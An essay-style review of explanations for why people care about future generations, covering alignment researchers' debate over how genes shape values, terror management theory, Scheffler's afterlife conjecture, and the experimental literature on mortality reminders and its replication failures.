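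All of this assumes that people have a general aversion to dying. AI alignment researchers, who are interested in how evolution got human brains to care about things as abstract as death, disagree about where that aversion comes from. Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares the problem to that of building an AI that values trees. The AI will probably learn some concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows which parts of the network will encode it or how. So nobody can write a program in advance that finds the concept and rewards the AI according to how many trees it thinks there are.

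Turner argues that the same problem arises with death. Children aren't born with a concept of death, and when they learn one, their brains probably store it in a place that genes could not have specified. Genes can build a circuit that responds to signals from the eye, because the cells that carry those signals develop in predictable places. Such a circuit might produce an automatic reaction to cute faces. But Turner infers that genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes the person afraid.

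This would not be a problem if everyone's brain stored the same concept in roughly the same relative position. Turner thinks the example of people born blind makes this unlikely. Their brains organise themselves very differently from those of sighted people, so a circuit wired to a fixed position would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about others in the usual way. He first put the chance that evolution had found some way of detecting thoughts like these at less than 4 per cent. After talking to Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent, and later lowered it to 3.

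Commenters on Turner's essay suggested less direct routes. Jan Kulveit pointed out that organisms regulated hunger, reproduction and their responses to danger long before their brains could learn complicated concepts. When a person recognises a lion, the body reacts, and the brain senses that reaction. Evolution could attach goals to these bodily signals without locating the brain's concept of a lion. Jacob Cannell proposed that a simple inborn circuit can stand in for a concept until the brain has learned it. In imprinting, for example, a young bird follows a moving object it sees early in life, usually its mother. This sometimes goes wrong, and a gosling may follow a person instead.

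Cannell, however, derives the fear of death from a general drive for control over one's future, which he calls empowerment, in the discussion under Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022). Researchers who study artificial agents measure empowerment by how many different futures an agent can bring about. In the simplest case, an agent that can reliably reach any of n distinguishable states has log₂ n bits of empowerment, so eight reachable states give it three bits. A dead agent can't change what happens to it, so only one outcome remains and its empowerment is zero. Anyone who values control and learns what death is will therefore rate it as the worst possible state, so Cannell doesn't think humans need an inborn fear of it. He adds that human babies show remarkably little fear of the many things that could kill them.

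If Cannell is right, the substitution problem changes. Someone who fears losing control might find an endowment with strict conditions more comforting than a grandchild, because the conditions would still direct other people's behaviour after the founder's death. This fear would explain the wish to shape the future better than it would explain the wish for future people to do well. The explanation would also stretch the definition of empowerment, which counts only what an agent can bring about while it can still act.

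Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, rejects Turner's style of argument. Genomes produce hearts, retinas and immune systems without inspecting a finished organ and working backwards. Genetic variants alter how a body develops, and the variants that lead to better results become more common. Miller sees no reason why fear of death should be different, and he thinks our inability to imagine how genes could produce it proves very little. He points out that thousands of other species have elaborate adaptations for avoiding death from predators, starvation and infection.

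Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, replied that their claim was about how selection can shape human values, not whether it does. An inborn circuit can't easily connect to a concept that the brain has yet to learn, so any genetic influence on that concept must work some other way. Steven Byrnes, whose work on learning in the brain influenced both men, similarly doubts that genes directly wire people to fear death, but allows that they could dispose people to learn the fear.

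Much of this disagreement comes from using "fear of death" in two senses. Miller means the systems that help an animal stay alive, which are clearly products of selection. Turner, Byrnes and Cannell mean the dread that a healthy person can feel when thinking about mortality. Miller's comparison with the retina doesn't show where that dread comes from, because a retina develops in the same position in nearly everyone and the concept of death may not. A plausible compromise is that genes make people alarmed by particular dangers, and people extend that alarm to death in general once they understand what the dangers have in common. The general fear would then be an example of the growth in goals that Ngo describes, one that happened before anyone thought about posterity.

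### Is there a survival instinct?

Evolutionary psychologists have made a related objection to terror management theory. Buss argues that it treats survival as the master motive when evolution depends on reproduction. Selection favors survival only as far as it helps an animal reproduce, and it often favors traits that increase reproduction but make survival less likely. A peacock's tail uses energy and attracts predators, but it also attracts mates. Buss explains men's willingness to take risks when competing with one another in a similar way, and notes that men die on average seven years younger than women.

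The objection to a general survival instinct applies to fear in particular. People readily learn to fear snakes, spiders, heights, darkness and strangers, all of which could have harmed their ancestors, and each danger calls for a different response. Navarrete and Fessler (2005) also reject a general instinct in *Normative Bias and Adaptive Challenges*, and Lee Kirkpatrick and Carlos Navarrete developed the criticism in 2006. Staying alive is too broad a problem for one instinct to solve, since it may require running, hiding, eating or keeping still. Cognition and Culture's *Is terror management theory dying?* quotes Navarrete and Fessler's example of Alaskan salmon, which swim upriver to breed and then die.

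Landau and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would rule out instincts for language, sociability and aggression, which are also too general to meet such a strict definition. This shows that the definition is too narrow, but the comparison with language is imperfect. Children everywhere acquire language through a recognisable course of development, whereas the ways people avoid drowning, starvation and infection have little in common except the result.

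The mortality-avoidance account could be true without such an instinct, as long as people dislike the prospect of their own deaths, which they could learn to do from many separate fears. But Buss also asks why awareness of death should produce terror, and this doesn't answer him. Such awareness might just as well lead people to plan their lives carefully or to have as much sex as possible. He also thinks that if anxiety about death really interfered with life, a simpler cure could have evolved than self-esteem, religion, prejudice and the rest of culture.

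Kirkpatrick argues that if self-awareness had brought paralysing terror, self-aware people would have left fewer descendants, and the trait would have disappeared before anyone could invent a culture to control the terror. A defender of the theory could answer that the terror was never so severe. If, for example, foresight let people raise 10 per cent more children and dread of death reduced that number by 3 per cent, foresight would still have spread. But dread with so small an effect would also give people much less reason to build whole systems of belief as a defence, so this answer protects the theory's evolutionary history but weakens its main claim.

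Navarrete and Fessler prefer to explain reactions to death in terms of alliances. In their view, a reminder of death is one of many signs of trouble that make people think about whom they can rely on, and so they become more loyal to their group. If they are right, this loyalty is to living people who might help, and it gives nobody a particular reason to care about people not yet born.

### Dying for others

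None of these objections excludes evolution from the mortality-avoidance account, and neither do terror management theorists. *The greedy I that gives*, following Solomon and his colleagues, describes self-preservation as existing "in the service of genetic replication". The mortality-avoidance and gene-propagation accounts differ in the immediate motive they propose, and one way to distinguish between these motives is to look at people who give up their lives. Reuben Baron, another critic of terror management theory, asked what motive a mother has when she risks her life to save her child.

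Selection can easily favour a love strong enough to override self-preservation. A mother who dies saving three young children preserves more of her distinctive genes than she loses, especially if she would have had no more children. To explain her sacrifice by a wish not to die, we have to treat the children as a way for her to continue. She would then be giving up perhaps forty years of a life that will end anyway so that something of her may last for centuries. That trade has some logic, but it is hard to believe that a mother running into a burning house has calculated it.

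Diotima noticed that animals do the same. The weakest will fight the strongest and die for their young, and she asks why, since they can't be acting from reason. She answers that mortal nature always seeks to be everlasting, as far as it can. This loosely describes what genes do, but it doesn't work as an account of a bird's fear of death, since the bird presumably doesn't know that it will die. Only the first step of the mortality-avoidance account applies to the bird.

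Her human examples are people who, she says, expected an immortal reputation, and they suit the account better. Achilles died to avenge his friend Patroclus, who was not a close relative. But the motives are hard to separate. Codrus, a legendary king of Athens, died to keep the kingdom for his sons, so he served his family as well as his reputation. Alcestis died in place of her husband, who was the father of her children and lived to bring them up.

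## Explanations that need neither goal

Alcestis may simply have wanted her husband to live, whether or not she would be there to see it. If so, we don't need to suppose that she was protecting her genes or trying to outlast her own death. On the third view, most concern for posterity is like this. People come to value a person, a craft, a city or a line of research, and the good of these things doesn't end when the person who values them dies.

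*The Afterlife* (Scheffler 2012), the lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, gives the fullest version of this view. Scheffler doesn't believe that people survive their own deaths, and he uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one dies. He distinguishes valuing something from merely believing that it is valuable. Someone may believe that opera is a great art and never think about it again. To value opera, a person must also be liable to feel joy or distress at how it fares, and must see reasons to act for its sake.

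Valuing something in this sense nearly always includes wanting it to last. A woman who values her village choir wants it to go on singing after she dies. Scheffler thinks wills matter to people largely because they seem to extend a person's power to look after the things they value beyond death.

### Two imagined catastrophes

Scheffler asks his audience to imagine living a life of normal length while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be dismayed, even though they wouldn't be there to see it, and would lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher might see little point in continuing the work, because a cure may take decades to find and its value lies in the many people it would save over a long period.

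Cancer researchers already expect to die before most of the benefits of their work arrive, and this doesn't discourage them. But the work would be pointless if everyone else were also going to die before then, because its goal would be impossible, and nobody pursues a goal that they know is impossible.

In the doomsday scenario, everyone's surviving friends and children also die, and horror at their deaths could account for the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but the human race will end with the people now alive. James imagines most of them becoming apathetic, losing interest even in sex, and lavishing affection on dolls and pets.

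| Scenario | Own life cut short? | Loved ones die early? | Humanity ends soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | No | No | No |
| Doomsday | No | Yes | Yes |
| Infertility | No | No | Yes |

Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He admits that this is speculation and that a novelist has no special authority on it. The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on his lectures, doubted that so many activities would be affected. Frankfurt thought a painter could still find it enormously satisfying to produce a marvellous painting that nobody would be alive to admire a month after the painter's death. Scheffler himself exempts relief from severe pain, and probably friendship, from the conjecture. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that the end of humanity would distress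 people and make some of their projects seem less worthwhile.

### Why fear for one's own life doesn't explain the distress

Everyone alive today will die within little more than a century, yet most people don't treat this as a catastrophe or conclude that their work is futile. In the infertile world, the same people die at the same ages. The only difference is that nobody new is born, so this must be what makes it a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that, in this respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival does.

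The distress might still be selfish if people were worried about their old age. The last generation would have no younger people to grow food or nurse them, and older generations might lose support too. Scheffler replies that a guarantee of comfort, perhaps from robot carers, wouldn't make people calm about human extinction. Or people in the novel might be upset because they had expected humanity to continue, whereas everybody grows up expecting to die. Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would be any more confident in the value of what they did. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on his sense of how people would react.

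Another thought experiment suggests that people want more than relief from anxiety. Suppose a powerful being offers the last generation either a real future for humanity or a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. Scheffler thinks they would not find the two equally good. They want the outcome itself, like the novelist who would rather have her books survive than die believing they will.

He also says he would choose, without hesitating, to die sooner while humanity survives rather than live longer as the only person left on earth. But this is weak evidence of concern for posterity, because years of complete solitude would make almost anyone miserable. A fairer test would be whether he would accept an extra year of ordinary life, in company, if humanity ended when that year was over.

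Scheffler's main claim is that people *depend* on future generations for the sense that their lives are worthwhile. They need not work harder for those generations than for themselves. People rarely notice this dependence because they take the survival of humanity for granted, so it could be strong even in someone who has never done anything for posterity.

### The reply from symbolic immortality

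Someone who traces concern for posterity to the fear of death can accept Scheffler's descriptions but explain them differently. If people hope to continue symbolically through what they leave behind, they need someone to leave it to. Universal infertility would take away that hope without shortening anyone's life.

Altshuler develops this reply in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*. He notes that people want to leave traces of themselves, such as children, memories and works of art. He then draws on Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity, in which survival consists of psychological connections and comes in degrees. Death breaks the direct connections, so nobody will remember the dead person's experiences from the inside or carry out their intentions as their own. But it leaves indirect ones, as when a pupil acts on a dead teacher's advice. A book has no experiences, so an author survives through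 it, in this thin sense, only if someone reads it. Altshuler argues that even if Parfit was wrong about identity, people's wish to leave traces suggests that they feel as if he were right.

Altshuler also objects to Scheffler's comparison between a person's own death and the end of humanity. People choose their projects knowing they will die, so it isn't surprising that death leaves those projects intact. A fair comparison would involve people who had always been immortal and suddenly learned that they would die. They might be planning to sail around the universe or record the death of every star, and the news would ruin their plans. Altshuler argues that posterity matters because human projects are adapted to mortality, so we can't say that it matters more to people than their own survival would if survival were possible.

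This weakens Scheffler's claim about which of the two matters more, but it does less to show that fear of death is the motive. A cancer researcher needs successors because the work takes longer than a life, but her mortality doesn't explain why she wants cancer cured. An immortal researcher could want the same thing and finish the work herself.

The two explanations also make different predictions when humanity survives but a person's traces don't, or the reverse. Suppose humanity will flourish long into the future, but a fire will destroy every record of one man's life and work. Or suppose humanity will die out, but visitors from another planet will find his books and admire them. If he cares about posterity as a means of partial survival, he should prefer the second outcome. Many people would surely prefer the first, though a vain author might not. Scheffler thinks non-human successors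 might offer some consolation, but he doubts that they would seem as good as the survival of our own species. Altshuler allows that people may have reasons for valuing posterity that have nothing to do with their own survival.

The wish to have a place in the future partly explains why people care about posterity. Scheffler compares a future that contains a person's surviving friends to a party the person had to leave early, where the other guests still know them. Membership of a nation or a religion can also give a place in the future to people who will leave no friends behind. This sounds close to symbolic immortality, but Scheffler uses it to explain only some of the comfort that people take in the survival of their friends and groups, and not the distress that remains when he removes particular people from the scenario.

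### Love, interest, valuation and reciprocity

In a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler sorted people's reasons for caring about posterity into four kinds. Meijers and Wolters (2020) describe these reasons in a review of the book and ask how they fit together.

Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity itself. People would grieve at its end even if none of their own plans depended on its survival. Reasons of interest come from the ways humanity's future benefits people now. Contributing to medical research or passing on a tradition can enrich their lives, but these activities would lose much of their point if nobody came afterwards. Reasons of valuation come from attachments to particular things, such as music or friendship, that can't continue without people.

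Reciprocity is a more surprising explanation, because future people can't do anything for the dead. Scheffler suggests that later generations depend on the living for a habitable planet, while the living depend on later generations for confidence that their own activities are worthwhile. He thinks this is similar enough to ordinary mutual dependence to move people who care about reciprocity. Meijers and Wolters find it hard to see how this dependence gives the living a reason to care about later generations. They also ask whether people return everyday favours partly because they think it is morally right, which would make reciprocity less of an alternative to moral duty than Scheffler intended.

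The four motives do not explain the origin of the concern equally well. Meijers and Wolters suggest that love is fundamental, because people would have no stake in projects that outlast them if they didn't already care about what happens later. Scheffler largely agrees about reasons of interest. The prospect of patients to cure makes a researcher's life better only because she wants them cured. Reciprocity presupposes the same concern, since the end of humanity would hardly distress people who were indifferent to it. That leaves love of humanity and attachment to particular things as the motives to explain.

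Both are attachments to things that already exist. Scheffler argues that nobody can value a friend they haven't met the way they value an old one, so concern for posterity begins with humanity as it is and extends forward because people want what they value to continue. If so, we should expect people to want the chain of generations to go on in good conditions, but not necessarily to want as many future people as possible.

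### How the far future became something to care about

Even the wish for humanity to continue seems to have limits. Scheffler recalls a scene in *Annie Hall* where a nine-year-old boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The audience laughs because this is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks most people want humanity to last for a long and indefinite time after their deaths but aren't troubled that it will end eventually. He suspects they can't relate such lengths of time to the scale on which they judge what matters.

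Some people care, or at least try to care, about people who don't exist yet and may never exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is concerned about what he calls "astronomical waste", the loss of the immense number of good lives that settling other parts of the universe could make possible. Almost all of those lives would belong to such people. Attachment to existing things doesn't easily explain this concern, and it is even harder to see how selection could have produced it directly.

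Bostrom came up as a difficult case in an online discussion of whether human evolution is a good guide to training AI. One participant had argued that human values are ones a brain can easily learn. People get frequent feedback during their lives about food, sex, love and revenge, whereas feedback about the long-run success of their genes is rare and mostly comes after they are dead. Another participant asked how Bostrom could have come to care about astronomical waste if his values came only from feedback within his lifetime. The answer was that this concern came from culture, because biology could not have supplied it. It took thousands of years for people even to develop the idea that a short life might affect the long future.

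But a concept alone doesn't give anyone a motive. Many people know that the sun will last for billions of years and feel nothing about it. The participant who raised the example suggested that some people value philosophy and so come to care about whatever they think it correctly implies. A child might win praise for sharing fairly, then learn to think it unfair to ignore a stranger just because he lives far away. As a student, she might meet the argument that distance in time matters no more than distance in space. Teachers and friends would reward each step within her lifetime, so she could come to care about the year 2500 without ever being rewarded for affecting it.

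This explanation fits someone who minds being inconsistent and whose friends admire people for following an argument. It works less well for a farmer who plants slow-growing trees and has never heard of Bostrom, but attachment to his land and family may be enough to explain what he does. The wish for something to last for ever is older than modern cosmology, since Diotima already spoke of people who sought undying fame. The idea that humanity as a whole has a very long future, which present actions could improve or destroy, came later.

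Culture may have favoured concern for later generations in another way. Scheffler describes traditions as practices that people organise to preserve what they value beyond any one lifetime. Suppose two schools of music are equally popular, but only one teaches its pupils that they have a duty to train others. After ten generations, that school is more likely to survive, and so is the sense of duty. Each teacher needs no motive beyond the respect of living colleagues, but selection has acted on the practice for centuries, so this differs from a short-range motive that happens to extend far into the future. If many traditions spread like this, cultural selection has favoured long-range concern even though genetic selection has not.

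### People who say that distance in time makes no difference

Bostrom is an unusual case, but psychologists have found many people who at least claim to care equally about all future generations. Stylianos Syropoulos and his colleagues call this disposition "impartial intergenerational beneficence". Between 2023 and 2025 they developed a questionnaire to identify people who have it and compared them with everyone else.

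*The Motivation to Protect Future Generations as a Source of Meaning*, by Manalili, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, reports two online surveys that used the questionnaire. Participants rate seven statements, one of which is that we should act wisely because what we do today will influence countless people in the future. They rate each statement from 0 to 100 for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now. To count as impartial, they must score at least 75 for the nearest period and no lower for any of the others. In the first survey, 172 of about 760 people (23 per cent) met this standard. In the second, 223 of 782 (29 per cent) did.

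These figures probably overstate how many people have a strong motive to help the distant future. Participants rated all four periods at once, so anyone who wanted to appear consistent could move each slider to the same place. Agreeing with the statements also required no sacrifice. In Scheffler's terms, people who agreed may believe future generations matter without valuing them. The cut-off also leaves out some people who care strongly, since someone whose scores fell from 95 to 94 would not count as impartial, while someone who gave 75 throughout would.

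The classification does correlate with other attitudes and some behaviour. Manalili and colleagues report from the group's earlier work that impartial people show more concern for marginalised groups alive today, support ambitious climate policies more strongly and are more likely to donate to altruistic causes. They also score higher on honesty and humility and lower on manipulativeness. This pattern is more consistent with concern for posterity being part of a general concern for others than with it being a special device for dealing with death.

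The surveys also measured the wish to make a positive impact on others and the wish to be remembered. On a seven-point scale, impartial people in the first survey averaged 6.06 for impact, compared with 5.38 for everyone else, and 5.03 for being remembered, compared with 4.56. The standardised difference was about twice as large for impact (0.64 against 0.33), and the second survey showed a similar pattern. If impartial concern came mainly from the desire to escape oblivion, we might expect a larger difference in the wish to be remembered. But symbolic immortality can include living on through one's influence, even anonymously, so a defender of that explanation could count the wish for impact as evidence too.

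Impartial people reported a greater sense of purpose and felt that their lives mattered more, which fits Scheffler's idea that people draw meaning from a future they care about. They were no more satisfied with their lives, and in the first survey they were no less anxious or depressed. These are all correlations, and people who already find life meaningful may have more attention to spare for the distant future.

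### Explanation or description

Saying that people care about posterity because they value humanity may sound circular. In a review of Scheffler's later book, the philosopher Greaves objects that he mostly observes that future generations do matter to us, while the usual moral theories try to show why they should. Her objection is about justification, but a similar one applies to causes, since Scheffler doesn't try to say where the attachments came from. He sets aside evolutionary explanations of the wish for descendants because they wouldn't show that the wish is absent or insincere, and because people without children can satisfy the same need through friends, pupils or a nation.

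If Scheffler is right about valuing, a goal that reaches past death needs no special source, such as genes or the fear of dying. A person who wants the choir to flourish would have to add a condition to limit that wish to their own lifetime, and nothing in ordinary life teaches people to add one. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the lectures, similarly holds that people's demoralisation at the thought of doomsday makes sense regardless of how they feel about their own deaths.

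Evolution may still explain why humans form such attachments. Kindness that began with kin could have made people capable of loving strangers, and Scheffler's account allows for this. But it conflicts with the claims that people are really pursuing the survival of their genes and that they want posterity as a substitute for staying alive.

The attachment explanation only redescribes people's concern for posterity unless someone measures attachments separately and uses them to predict that concern. Among people with equally large families and an equal fear of death, those devoted to long-lived things, such as mathematics or an old monastery, should care more about later centuries than those whose main pleasures end when they die. Manalili and colleagues measured people's wish for a legacy but not attachments of this kind, so their surveys can't test this prediction.

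## Whether thinking about death increases concern for posterity

The mortality-avoidance account is easier to test by experiment than the attachment explanation, because researchers can make someone think about death but can't give them a lifelong devotion to mathematics. If people care about posterity partly because doing so protects them from thoughts of death, they should care more when those thoughts are stronger. Psychologists have published several hundred experiments on reminders of death since the 1980s. Most measured attitudes, often towards the participants' own country, and only a few measured anything close to concern for posterity.

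### How the experiments work

Wisman and Goldenberg (2005), in *From the Grave to the Cradle*, used the usual procedure to test whether thoughts of death make people want children. Seventy-six students at the Free University of Amsterdam sat in separate cubicles and did what they thought were unrelated tasks on a computer. After some personality questions, a randomly chosen group described the emotions they felt when thinking about their own death, then wrote what they thought would happen to them when they physically died. The control group answered the same two questions about watching television. Everyone then completed a 20-item mood questionnaire and a word puzzle. Finally, they said how many children, from none to six, they would like to have in fantasy and in reality, and the researchers averaged the two answers.

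Thinking about television upsets hardly anyone, so a difference between these groups might come from thinking about something unpleasant rather than about death in particular. Many experimenters, including Wisman and Goldenberg in later studies, therefore ask the control group about a visit to the dentist or dental pain instead.

The mood questionnaire shows whether the death prompt makes people feel worse, which it usually doesn't, and it also creates a delay. Terror management theorists think people first respond to conscious thoughts of death directly, such as by telling themselves that death is a long way off or resolving to get fit. The theorists expect symbolic defences, such as praising one's country, to appear a few minutes later, when people are no longer thinking about death but the idea still comes to mind easily. The word puzzle measures how easily it comes to mind, since a participant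 who completes COFF_ _ as "coffin" rather than "coffee" is presumably readier to think of death.

The mortality-avoidance account predicts that people who have just thought about death will show more concern for posterity than a control group, at least if their culture treats children, works or later generations as a way of living on. Wade-Benzoni (2006), in *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future*, predicted more specifically that reminders of death would make people more generous towards future generations than towards needy people alive today, because helping contemporaries does less to satisfy a wish for immortality. This prediction is more informative because a reminder that simply made people kinder would benefit both future generations and needy contemporaries.

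### The desire for children

Wisman and Goldenberg ran four experiments with 359 students, whose average age was about 21. The table gives the average number of children each group wanted.

| Experiment | Group | Control | After thinking about death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men | 2.00 | 2.78 |
| 1 | Women | 2.53 | 2.30 |
| 2 | Men | 2.13 | 2.87 |
| 2 | Women | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| 3 | Men | 1.91 | 2.85 |
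| 3 | Women | 2.42 | 2.03 |
| 4 | Women who read that children harm careers | 2.75 | 2.38 |
| 4 | Women who read that children and careers are compatible | 2.05 | 2.75 |

Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Among the men, d was about 0.9 in the first experiment, 0.6 in the second and 1.0 in the third. These are large effects, but the groups had only 19 to 27 men. With 20 people in each group, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so small studies that get a significant result tend to overestimate the effect. The men's result in the second experiment narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

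Wisman and Goldenberg had expected men and women to differ. A career is another way to meet a culture's standards, and the women in their samples were more likely than the men to think that children would interfere with it. In the third experiment, thinking about death reduced the number of children wanted by women with strong career ambitions but made no difference to women with weaker ones. This explanation might lead us to expect the less ambitious women to want more children after the death prompt, as the men did. Wisman and Goldenberg suggest that they didn't because they already wanted almost three, close to the most that participants generally wanted.

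The fourth experiment tested the explanation by giving 80 women a fake newspaper article about working mothers. Among those who read that children and careers were compatible, thinking about death raised the average number of children wanted from 2.05 to 2.75. But women in the control group who read the discouraging article also wanted 2.75 on average, close to the figures for women in the earlier control groups. The 2.05 was the lowest average for any control group of women, and Wisman and Goldenberg hadn't expected it and could only speculate about why it occurred. Much of the apparent increase may therefore come from an unusually low control average.

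They also looked for signs that the thought of children protects people from thoughts of death. In the second experiment, participants said how many children they wanted and then rated an essay praising the Netherlands. Women who had thought about death liked the essay more than women in the control group did, but men showed no such difference. Wisman and Goldenberg inferred that the men's wish for children had already protected them from thoughts of death, so they had less need to defend their country. Testing whether the question about children made the difference would have required some men to rate the essay without answering it first, but every man answered it.

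According to an abstract by Peraza and Soenke, Fritsche and colleagues (2007) also found that reminders of death increased the desire for children. In *Quality of Romantic Relationships and Mortality Salience Predict Parenthood vs. Career-Oriented Intentions* (2023), Contu, Ambrosio and colleagues expected the effect of a death reminder to depend on the quality of a person's relationship. In Wisman and Goldenberg's experiments, however, simply having a partner had made no difference.

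Even if thinking about death reliably changed people's desire for children, we would learn little about most of their concern for posterity. A 21-year-old asked how many children he wants can say three without giving anything up or having thought about what their lives will be like. The question is also only about his own children, so it can't show why anyone cares about strangers in the year 2500.

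### Gifts to future people and the wish for a legacy

Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and her colleagues tested her prediction about future generations in *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012). They studied "intergenerational dilemmas", in which helping later people requires a sacrifice now (Association for Psychological Science, *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*). In one experiment, participants could donate money from a lottery prize. People normally give less to others in the future than to others in the present, but participants who had thought about death gave more to those in the future. Herbert reports in *Legacy in Mind* that another experiment found the same reversal and traced it to a wish to connect with future generations.

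Of all the studies of death reminders, this one comes closest to measuring concern for posterity. But a reversal doesn't mean that people became more generous overall, because they may have given more to future people by giving less to people in need today. Thinking about death may also make people more patient in general. *Thinking about death makes people value the future, study suggests* (Dolan, 2015) describes experiments by Nicholas Kelley and Brandon Schmeichel in which thinking about death made participants put more value on money they would receive later. Gifts to future people may therefore reflect the same patience.

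In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) tested the wish for a legacy directly, without mentioning death. They recruited 312 Americans online. Half wrote a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for, and the others wrote nothing. All participants then answered questions about climate change and chose how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to an environmental charity. The essay writers offered $3.34 on average, and the others offered $2.31 (d = 0.34). The essay writers also reported stronger intentions to act on climate change (d = 0.36) and slightly stronger beliefs about it (d = 0.23).

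The instructions asked the essay writers to think about how they would have a positive impact on future generations, for example by teaching skills. This comes close to asking them to care about posterity, and might have increased their donations even if they had no interest in being remembered. Because the control group wrote nothing, the effort of writing a thoughtful essay could also explain some of the difference. The donations also cost very little. In a pilot study, one of 245 participants won the $10, so pledging an extra dollar cost each person less than half a cent on average.

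Zaval and colleagues tried to show that the essay worked by strengthening the wish for a legacy. At the end of the session, participants rated how much they cared about leaving a positive legacy and about what future generations would think of them. Essay writers scored higher (d = 0.27), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole effect on climate beliefs and part of the effect on intentions. The evidence that it explained the effect on donations was weaker. Participants also gave these ratings after making their donations, so pledging money might have led some of them to rate legacy as more important.

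If the result is reliable, it supports one part of the mortality-avoidance account, that wanting to be remembered leads people to help those who live after them. It isn't evidence that fear of death makes people want to be remembered, since a person can want to leave a good name without being afraid to die.

### Death reminders in older people

Generativity is concern for guiding and providing for the next generations, and it covers more than having children. The most widely used questionnaire, the Loyola Generativity Scale, asks about passing on knowledge, caring for others, contributing to a community and leaving something that lasts. *Increases in Generative Concern among Older Adults following Reminders of Mortality* (Maxfield, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) reports two studies comparing older and younger adults. In the first, participants solved a word-search puzzle either with or without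 words about death. The death words increased generativity in the older adults but not in the younger ones. Without them, the two age groups scored about the same.

In the second study, participants chose between benefiting society without becoming famous and becoming famous without benefiting society. After a reminder of death, older adults leaned further towards benefiting society, while younger adults' preferences did not change. If people seek symbolic immortality so that others will remember them, we might expect the reminder to push them towards fame instead, unless anonymous influence again counts as a way of living on.

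*Older Adults and the Fear of Death* (Major, Whelton and colleagues, 2016) tested a similar idea on 179 people aged 60 to 89 in Edmonton, Canada, each with at least one adult child. One group solved a word-search puzzle containing six death-related words that the instructions didn't ask them to find. Another answered the two standard questions about death, and a third answered the same questions about dental pain. After a delay task, everyone filled in the Loyola scale.

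Major and colleagues had already measured generativity with a different questionnaire and adjusted the results for it. The adjusted average was 80.2 for the puzzle group, 77.7 for those who wrote about death and 77.4 for those who wrote about dental pain. The puzzle group scored significantly higher than the other two combined (p = 0.025), but an overall comparison of the three groups was not significant (p = 0.078). The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation with the adjustment and less than one point without it, because the puzzle group had started with slightly lower generativity. Major and colleagues had good reasons for the adjustment and planned it in advance, but the result depends heavily on it.

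The standard questions about death had no effect on generativity. Major and colleagues had expected this from earlier work with older adults. They suggest that people in their seventies are used to thinking openly about death and respond only when they don't notice the reminder. That may be true, but the young men in Amsterdam responded to the standard questions, and Maxfield's younger adults didn't respond to the puzzle. The theory fits all these results only if the effect depends on age, sex, ambition, the type of reminder and which kind of concern researchers measure. Each condition is reasonable, but together they allow almost any pattern to count as support unless researchers state in advance which one they expect.

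### Attempts to repeat the findings

The studies of posterity belong to a literature on death reminders whose findings other researchers have had trouble reproducing. In a 2010 review, Burke and colleagues estimated the average effect of death reminders at d = 0.82, which is unusually large for social psychology. But the published studies were often small. The first experiment in the field, in 1989, had only 32 participants in one version of the test. If journals publish small studies mainly when they find an effect, the average in a review will be too high. Large preregistered replications, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, are less prone to this problem.

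Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, tried to repeat the effect on patriotism with 101 Norwegian students and then with 784 Americans online, but found it in neither experiment. The first experiment also used essays about democratic values after a terrorist attack to test whether thinking about death made people defend values unrelated to hostility to outsiders, and found no such effect.

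Both experiments also asked participants how they would share a hypothetical lottery prize with people who were closely or distantly related to them. Based on terror management theory, Sætrevik and Sjåstad expected people who had thought about death to give more to non-relatives, so that a wider circle would remember them. A rival theory about alliances predicted that they would give more to genetic relatives. The results supported neither prediction. This tested whether thinking about death makes people extend help to others who might remember them, but it didn't test concern for posterity, because the recipients were alive.

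Many Labs 4, in which many laboratories ran the same experiment, tried to replicate one of the field's best-known findings, that thoughts of death make Americans favour a pro-American essay over an anti-American one. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) lists this attempt among several recent failures. But FORRT's *Culturally Divergent Responses to Mortality Salience*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success as well as one failure for a study of how culture affects responses to thoughts of death.

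Rife and colleagues tested an earlier step, whether the standard questions bring death to mind at all. Twenty-two laboratories in 11 countries collected data from 3,447 students. Participants wrote about their own death or about dental pain, then did a word task, either immediately or after reading a short article about a renovated hotel. In one version of the task, they completed 25 word fragments, six of which could become words such as "grave" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced 0.17 more death words on average, or about one extra word for every six people. In another version, participants made words from a set of letters, and the difference was 0.06.

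The delay reduced the effect. On the fragment task, people who had written about death produced an average of 0.2 fewer death words if they read the hotel article first. If the groups were about the same size, these averages imply roughly 0.27 extra death words without a delay and 0.07 with one. Terror management theorists had expected the opposite, that people would suppress thoughts of death at first and find them easier to reach after a few minutes. The studies of children and generativity described above relied on that idea when they put other tasks between the reminder and the outcome.

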